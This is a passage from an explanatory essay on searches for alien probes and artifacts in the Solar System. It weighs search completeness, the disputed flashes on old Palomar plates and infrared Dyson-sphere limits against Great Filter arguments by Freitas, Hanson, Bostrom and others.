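This is a real result for probes of the size Freitas had in mind, but a narrow one. The plates covered a strip only 5 degrees wide around L4 and L5, and they could detect only objects moving at certain speeds. *A Dedicated Lunar Trojan Asteroid Survey with Small Ground-Based Telescopes* (2021) describes the first dedicated survey in nearly 40 years. That survey covered 8,340 square degrees, though only to 15th magnitude, and found nothing. It concluded that there are at most about five objects there above a certain brightness, which corresponds to a diameter of some 25 meters for an object that reflects a tenth of the light.

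### From completeness to probability

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how confident an unsuccessful search should make us that a region is empty. Let $f$ be the search completeness, the share of the region examined finely enough to reveal a probe. Images too coarse to show one count for nothing. Let $\Theta$ be the odds, before anyone looks, that the region is empty. Then the general probability formula from the previous section, applied to probes in one region, becomes

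$$P(\text{empty} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\Theta}{\Theta + 1 - f}.$$

With even odds, $\Theta = 1$ and the probability is $1/(2-f)$, which rises from one half when nothing has been searched to 1 when the search is complete. The table shows the probability for their estimates of $f$, first with even odds, as they assumed, and then with two other starting odds.

| Region | $f$ | Empty, if probes had a 50% chance beforehand | If 10% | If 90% |
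|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | 0.77 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.27 to 1 |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | at most 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For the belts, the estimated chance of a probe being there is still whatever one assumed before searching. If the Moon, Mars and the two belts each had an independent 50% chance of holding a probe, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them did. Someone who is unsure whether the Solar System contains any probe should therefore start with a much lower chance for each region.

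Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also doubted that a probe could stay at a Lagrange point without an engine, because the pressure of sunlight would push a 1- to 10-meter object out of its orbit. Freitas had calculated from earlier orbital simulations that this pressure hardly matters for anything larger than 0.2 meters. If Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu are right, we can learn little about dead probes from the searches near L4 and L5, because such probes would have drifted away.

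### What has changed since 1985

The surface figures are the most out of date. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon since 2009, at resolutions down to half a meter. Vidal and colleagues list images of Mars at 1-meter resolution for about 1% of the planet, ten times Freitas's figure. If we count the whole Moon, cameras have now covered about 39 million square kilometers of solid ground beyond the Earth finely enough to show a 10-meter probe. That is about 75 times as much as in 1985, but less than 4% of the total. The maps Vidal and colleagues list for Mercury have a resolution of 250 meters, and those for Uranus's moons about 10 kilometers.

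But no human has inspected the vast majority of the lunar orbiter's more than two million images, according to Haqq-Misra, Ashtari and colleagues (2022) in *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey*. Software has picked out the Apollo 15 landing site, but Vidal and colleagues write that nobody has yet searched the archive systematically. Such a search would have to tell a 10-meter spacecraft from a 10-meter boulder. So the value of 0.5 for the Moon describes how much has been photographed, and the share that has been searched is far smaller.

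Filling the gaps in the search would be fairly cheap. Haqq-Misra and colleagues propose to rule out structures larger than 10 meters on every solid surface in the Solar System, which requires images with pixels no more than 3 meters wide. Such images exist for most of the Moon.

Knowledge of open space has changed less. Astronomers have now cataloged well over a million asteroids, so Freitas's complaint that the belt is poorly cataloged no longer holds for the larger asteroids. But an object's orbit and brightness don't show whether it is metal or rock. Vidal and colleagues cite an argument by Loeb and Cloete that one "dark comet", an object with an unexplained acceleration, matches the Soviet spacecraft Venera 2, which would mean that astronomers mistook a spacecraft for a natural object.

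The new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should photograph the southern sky every few nights to about magnitude 24, which only the best telescopes could reach in Freitas's day. That is enough to reveal a dark 10-meter object out to about 0.15 AU. Over several years, many objects whose orbits bring them near Earth will come within range, but a probe that stays in the asteroid belt won't. Freitas's claim that more than 99.99% of space is unexplored for objects of this size is still true.

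No newer overall estimate has replaced the one in Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's 2011 paper. Sheikh's *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls the completeness of searches for artifacts in the Solar System "extremely low", although existing instruments could do much more. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) finds it unsurprising that nobody has discovered a probe of 1 to 10 meters. Both papers rely on the 2011 paper.

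Astronomers have also begun to check objects that pass through from other stars. The third confirmed one, 3I/ATLAS, appeared in July 2025. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) concludes that the observations strongly support the view that it is a comet. Radio astronomers still searched it for artificial signals. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, used the Allen Telescope Array in California, and *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a search with a giant dish in China. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, looked for signals between 1 and 12 gigahertz the day before its closest approach to the Earth in December. They found none down to a tenth of a watt,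 which is less than a mobile phone can emit. However, these searches covered only one object and would have missed a probe that wasn't transmitting.

### Flashes on old plates

The most disputed evidence comes from photographs taken before October 1957, when the first human satellite went into orbit. A glint of sunlight from something flat and shiny above the Earth would be hard to explain before that date. A team led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel has studied plates from the Palomar sky survey, which Freitas had dismissed as snapshots that "don't count as a search". On a plate from April 12, 1950, the team found nine starlike points in one small field. The points don't appear on plates taken half an hour earlier or six days later.

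Critics suspect that the flashes are flaws in the photographic emulsion. Villarroel's team answered with a statistical test. An orbiting object stops glinting when it enters the Earth's shadow, but flaws should be as common in that part of the sky as elsewhere. Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026) report in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* that, among 107,875 candidate flashes, the number in the shadow is 7.6 standard deviations below the expected number. They estimate that about a third of the candidates are reflections and that up to two thirds may be false.

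Their critics, Watters and colleagues, found no shortfall in a more strictly filtered sample, and held that nobody had verified a single flash. Villarroel and colleagues replied that a sample of 4,866 is too small. If the effect is real, it should show up there at only about

$$7.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{4866}{107875}} \approx 1.6$$

standard deviations. That is a fair defense, but their own result weakens too when they use only the central part of each plate, away from flaws at the edges. The shortfall is still about 30%, but its significance drops to 2.6 standard deviations. They attribute this to the smaller number of flashes.

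Others have studied plates from different telescopes. *Searching for Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (2026) describes a search of pre-1957 plates in another digital archive. Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, then showed that such flashes have the same comet-shaped blur that the telescope's optics gave to stars away from the center of the view. An emulsion flaw would not naturally have that shape, which is good evidence that light made at least some of the marks. Busko adds that the shape doesn't reveal where the light came from. *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (August 2026) still treats individual points as ambiguous.

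New observations would be more convincing than more statistical analysis of old plates. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes looking for glints at and beyond the altitude of geosynchronous satellites, about 36,000 kilometers. If two telescopes recorded the same flash, a flaw in one instrument could not explain it. For now, the plates do not establish that a probe was there, nor can they support the claim that near-Earth space was empty.

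### Probes that hide

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu divided the zoo hypothesis into a testable version and an untestable one. In the testable version, nobody is trying to conceal the probes, and we have missed them because they are small and space is large. In the untestable version, a civilization far ahead of ours is deliberately hiding them. No search, however thorough, could count against that version, so they compared it to a faith and set it aside.

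Freitas had made much the same distinction in 1983. He reasoned that we would already have found a probe whose makers wanted us to find it, and that we can't find one whose makers wanted to hide it. His case about the search record therefore rests on probes whose makers don't care whether we find them. Further searching could undermine that case, because each region that astronomers examine finely enough and find empty raises $f$, and with it the probability that no unconcealed probe is there. For a perfectly hidden probe, $f$ stays at zero, so a failed search is evidence neither for nor against it. Someone who responds to each failed search by supposing a smaller probe makes a testable claim every time, but may never accept that the search is over.

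Civilizations that deliberately hide from us may still leave detectable debris. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, builds on Alexey Arkhipov's suggestion that any spacefaring civilization produces a great deal of debris, even if it never leaves its own planetary system. Starlight would push micron-sized specks of it, such as fragments of unusual alloys, into interstellar space. Some would drift into the Solar System, and civilizations that had agreed to leave us alone might have no way to stop them. The Moon's soil has been collecting such dust for billions of years. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) argues that searching a cubic meter of this soil could begin to limit estimates of how many technological civilizations the Galaxy has ever had. Finding nothing would be evidence against a large number of them, hidden or not, but the strength of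 that evidence depends on how much debris each one sheds, which nobody knows.

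## Does the argument reach the Great Filter?

A civilization that mined one planetary system after another across the Galaxy would be much easier to notice than Freitas's small, silent probes, and he accepted that none is doing so now. In 1983 he wrote that galactic civilizations making "extensive and exploitative use" of highly visible technology, which he called "rapacious", must be very rare or nonexistent. He repeated the concession in the magazine essay a year later but left it out of the *Icarus* paper.

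He also accepted Hart's point that a preference for staying home cannot explain every civilization's absence, since some might be unable to resist expanding. Freitas concluded that something may stop the expansionists, an effect he called "cosmic censorship", though he did not claim to know how it works. Perhaps such species destroy themselves before they spread far, and the distances between stars act as a quarantine. He pointed out that 99.9% of the species that have lived on Earth are extinct.

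### The civilizations Freitas left open

In the essay, Freitas asked whether the motives that have driven humans to settle new land would bring aliens here. Aliens who want wealth need materials and energy, he argued, and they can take both from lifeless star systems without danger or ethical trouble. Aliens fleeing a tyrant can live in space habitats like those the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed, and after generations in deep space they may not want to go near a planet. Overpopulation has easier solutions than emigration, such as rebuilding Jupiter as hollow spheres 10 kilometers wide with walls 10 meters thick. He estimated that this would provide the living area of a billion Earths, which is about right if only Earth's land counts. Colonists sent to other stars would become independent competitors for the same resources, too far away to share a culture with the senders. In the 1983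 paper he added that knowledge may be the only thing worth carrying between stars, in which case a civilization might explore without exploiting anything.

These explanations reasonably account for why nobody has settled the Earth, but several of them would leave signs elsewhere. Miners who spare inhabited systems would still mine the others. Hollow spheres made from as much material as Jupiter contains, orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would block about an eighth of the star's light.

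Freitas thought we would miss such things. Dust limits our view along the plane of the Galaxy to roughly 10,000 light-years, and even the sharpest radio observations could not make out a Dyson sphere (a swarm of structures that collects a star's light) much beyond that. He also suggested that the Galaxy's "missing mass" might be hydrogen that aliens had taken from stars and stored. Cosmologists have since found that most of this mass cannot be ordinary matter such as hydrogen.

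Freitas concluded that millions of civilizations may exist undetected, and that the evidence leaves open 99% of all possible types, a figure he admitted was a guess. Even if that figure is right, the remaining 1%, combined with millions of civilizations, implies a severe filter. Suppose the Galaxy has had a million civilizations and 1% of them tried to take it over. If censorship stopped 99.9% of those 10,000 attempts, about ten would have succeeded. For a good chance that none did, the success rate must be below one in 10,000. The filter also lies ahead of us, since those civilizations have reached at least our level. Freitas noticed this gloomy reading himself and remarked that pessimists might expect human voracity to end in our own annihilation.

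### Hanson's datum

The economist Robin Hanson examined this trade-off in *The Great Filter* (1998). He started from the observation that nothing we see looks colonized on a large scale. Nobody has dismantled Jupiter or the Sun, restructured most of the asteroid belt, or visibly altered the nearby stars. Astronomers can explain the stars and other galaxies by lifeless physical processes. He inferred that no civilization in our past light cone, the region from which light could have reached us by now, has begun a lasting expansion at close to the speed of light, unless it did so too recently for us to know.

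Let $p$ be the chance that a given star has produced such an expansion in time for us to notice it. Among $N$ stars, the expected number of expansions is $Np$. Since we see none, $Np$ is probably not much greater than 1. With about $10^{22}$ stars in the visible universe,

$$p \lesssim 10^{-22}.$$

The Great Filter is whatever makes this number so small. Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to visible expansion: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and colonization. At least one of them must be far less likely than it looks. The improbability could also be spread over many steps. Eleven with a one-in-a-hundred chance each would be enough, because $(10^{-2})^{11} = 10^{-22}$.

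Life's early appearance on Earth does not mean that its origin was an easy step. Hanson showed why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar almost always fails. When all five do open within the hour, the last three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, although one is normally a hundred times harder than another. We too can only look back on a history that succeeded, so we cannot tell how hard a hard step was from the time it took.

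Hanson did not cite Freitas, but he allowed for a similar possibility when he wrote that small colonies in the asteroid belt could be hard to detect. His argument does not need the Solar System to be empty. It relies on Jupiter being intact and the stars looking natural, which would still be true if someone found a ten-meter probe on the Moon. The poor search record that undermines Tipler's premise therefore does little to weaken Hanson's.

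### Competition against restraint

Freitas also argued that aliens may not want to expand. Hanson replied that only a few have to want to. When imperial China gave up exploration for a time, competing peoples in Europe explored instead. A society that allows its members to act on different views will eventually produce some who leave, and among colonists, those who spread fastest will come to outnumber the rest. He thought aliens might leave a few places alone as nature preserves, but he doubted that they would preserve nearly everything we can see and keep out every poacher.

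He supported this by claiming that historic population growth rates, which he put at more than 0.001% a year, would exhaust the computing resources of the observable universe within a million years. At 0.001% a year, a population grows only about 22,000-fold in that time. But at 0.1% it grows by a factor of $10^{434}$, so the claim holds at rates that are still modest.

Selection needs variation, however, and Hanson admitted that a world government controlling reproduction, economic growth and the spread of ideas could prevent selection. If civilizations usually came under such control before they left home, there would be no rival colonists for selection to favor. He thought this could not happen reliably enough to explain much of the filter, and no one defending Freitas's argument has shown that it would.

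A physical obstacle is a better reply because it would stop every civilization alike. Drake (1985) listed the possibility that space contains undiscovered particles about a centimeter across. A ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a one-gram particle with the energy of about 100 tons of TNT. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes a more general explanation called mundanity, in which the Galaxy has a modest number of civilizations and none has the ability or the desire to engineer on an astronomical scale. If interstellar travel is nearly impossible, that would be a filter too, but a fairly harmless one, because, as Hanson accepted, we may well survive even though we will not get far.

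Engineered stars might also look natural. Hanson considered this, and also that astronomers might have badly misunderstood what natural stars look like. Freitas had suggested that swarms of small habitats would be less observable than one giant structure, but both must release the starlight they capture as heat. A civilization could escape notice more easily by using only dim stars, which are much more numerous and longer-lived than bright ones but supply little of a galaxy's light. It might then occupy most of a galaxy's stars and hardly change the galaxy's total output.

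### A filter defined by what we can see

In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defined the filter differently, as one or more highly improbable steps between an Earthlike planet and a civilization that we could see with our current technology. By this definition, none of Freitas's quiet civilizations would have passed through the filter, even if they had thrived for a billion years without our noticing.

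Yet Bostrom concluded that if the filter lies ahead, we should expect to go extinct before we can colonize the Galaxy. To infer extinction from the absence of visible civilizations, he had to show that advanced civilizations would not choose to stay quiet. He gave five reasons. Life on Earth spreads wherever it can, humans have done the same, and most resources are in space. A civilization that stays home might change its mind, and a single expansionist one would be enough to fill the Galaxy. The first two reasons generalize from one planet. The last is Hart's point, and it fails if something stops every expansionist civilization. Bostrom admitted that he could not conclusively rule out that all civilizations hide, but he set that possibility aside as less plausible. His conclusion about extinction is therefore more vulnerable to Freitas's objections than Hanson's datum is.

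Bostrom hoped that Mars would prove lifeless. If life had arisen there independently, the origin of life could not be very improbable, so more of the filter would probably lie ahead of us. Hanson made the same argument about radio signals from aliens, and added that signals from a nearer source would be worse news.

An alien probe would be even stronger evidence that the steps up to our level are passable, but it would also show that at least one species had got beyond them and reached another star. Suppose we think three possibilities are equally likely: civilizations like ours almost never arise, they often arise but nearly all die young, or they often arise and survive without expanding. Suppose also, for illustration, that our chance of finding a probe would be 0.01%, 1% and 10% respectively. After finding one, we should put the three possibilities at about 0.1%, 9% and 91%. We would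 then be nearly certain that the barrier to visible expansion lies ahead of us, but we would think it much more likely that civilizations choose not to expand or find it too difficult than that they die young. If the probe turned out to be a relic of a species that had died soon after launching it, we should raise the probability of early death again.

### Searching for waste heat

Hanson relied on the general impression that stars and galaxies look natural. Astronomers can test part of that impression by measuring heat. If a civilization builds structures that capture a fraction $\alpha$ of a star's light, the star's visible light falls to $1-\alpha$ of its original level, and the structures re-emit the captured energy mainly as infrared radiation. Structures at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, shine most brightly at a wavelength near 10 microns. Astronomers can detect the excess infrared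 even if the star and its structures appear as a single point of light, so Freitas's remarks about the sharpness of telescopes don't apply to this method.

Most of the data come from NASA's WISE satellite. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith and colleagues used it to examine about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which aliens could be reprocessing more than 85% of the starlight. According to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), 50 galaxies were consistent with aliens reprocessing more than 50% of it, but dust warmed by newly formed stars presumably explains them.

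Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, reported a far stricter limit from 19,617 galaxies. They concluded that at most 0.016% could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at 300 kelvin. For each galaxy, they calculated the most waste heat that its infrared brightness allows. They then divided three by about 18,600, the number of galaxies whose maximum fell below the threshold. Dividing three by the number of objects searched gives the usual 95% upper limit when a search detects nothing. But a galaxy that emitted that much heat would have a maximum above the threshold, so this method would exclude it from the count and could never record it as a detection. The other 5% of the sample, nearly a thousand galaxies, remain possible hosts, though ordinary dust probably accounts for their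 infrared light.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies but modeled the stars, dust and central black hole of each. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data in 1,419 cases. It could detect swarms that captured 4 to 5% of the light in old galaxies with little star formation, but swarms in spirals had to capture about 20% because dust makes them harder to detect. None of the real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light.

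In *Project Hephaistos I*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) combined WISE data on stars in our Galaxy with distances from the European satellite Gaia. They counted every star that resembled a Dyson sphere as a possible one, so their upper limits on the number of Dyson spheres are cautious.

| Search | Objects | Share of light captured | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 galaxies | over 85% | none |
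| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | 25% | under 2.6% |
| Suazo and colleagues | 270,000 stars within 330 light-years | 90% | under 2 in 100,000 |
| Suazo and colleagues | 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years | 90% | under 8 in 10,000 |

The last limit still allows about 230,000 Dyson spheres. Freitas's claim that we would not see giant factories beyond the nearest stars is out of date for our neighborhood, but not for most of the Galaxy.

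In 2024 the same project picked out seven candidates from about 5 million stars, all of them small, cool red dwarfs within 1,000 light-years. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these and three more and found the stars themselves ordinary. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star in the sky, too close for WISE to separate them. The project had underestimated the risk of such chance alignments because it considered only stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, and a background galaxy may be why WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that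 dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven. Astronomers have confirmed none of the candidates as a Dyson sphere.

These measurements support a very large filter, though a much smaller one than Hanson's. If each galaxy has $10^{11}$ stars and any one expansion would fill its own galaxy, finding none among 100,000 galaxies puts $p$ below about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ for civilizations that take more than 85% of the light. The 129 galaxies put the limit at about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ for those that take 25%. Hanson's figure of $10^{-22}$ depends on the assumption that we would notice expansion almost anywhere in the visible universe.

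Civilizations that use less energy would still go undetected. Curtis and colleagues calculate that an astronomer in a neighboring galaxy, using their method, would confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light-years.

### Two later positions

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, questions the expectation that we should have company. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply single best guesses for several factors. The paper gives an example with nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilization, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 of them and is almost certain not to be empty. But if every value between 0 and 0.2 is equally likely, there is a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty, because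 a few very low factors make the product tiny. Scientists are far less certain than this about how often life begins, so an empty sky should not surprise us much, and we need no special catastrophe ahead to explain it. This argument also applies to the wider silence, unlike Freitas's, which questions the observation rather than the expectation.

Hanson returned to the subject with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Loud aliens expand fast, visibly change the space they fill, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Quiet aliens do none of this. If evolution has to pass several hard steps, most civilizations should appear much later than ours, around long-lived stars. The paper explains our early appearance by proposing that loud aliens will have filled the universe by then, leaving no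 room for latecomers. The paper estimates that loud aliens already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. We don't see them because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do.

The model allows for quiet civilizations, but if loud civilizations start out as quiet ones, the chance of turning loud must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole history of our Galaxy. By the same proportion, Freitas's millions of quiet civilizations would require a chance below about one in 10 billion. Unless the model is wrong about why we are early, his cosmic censorship would have to be almost perfect.
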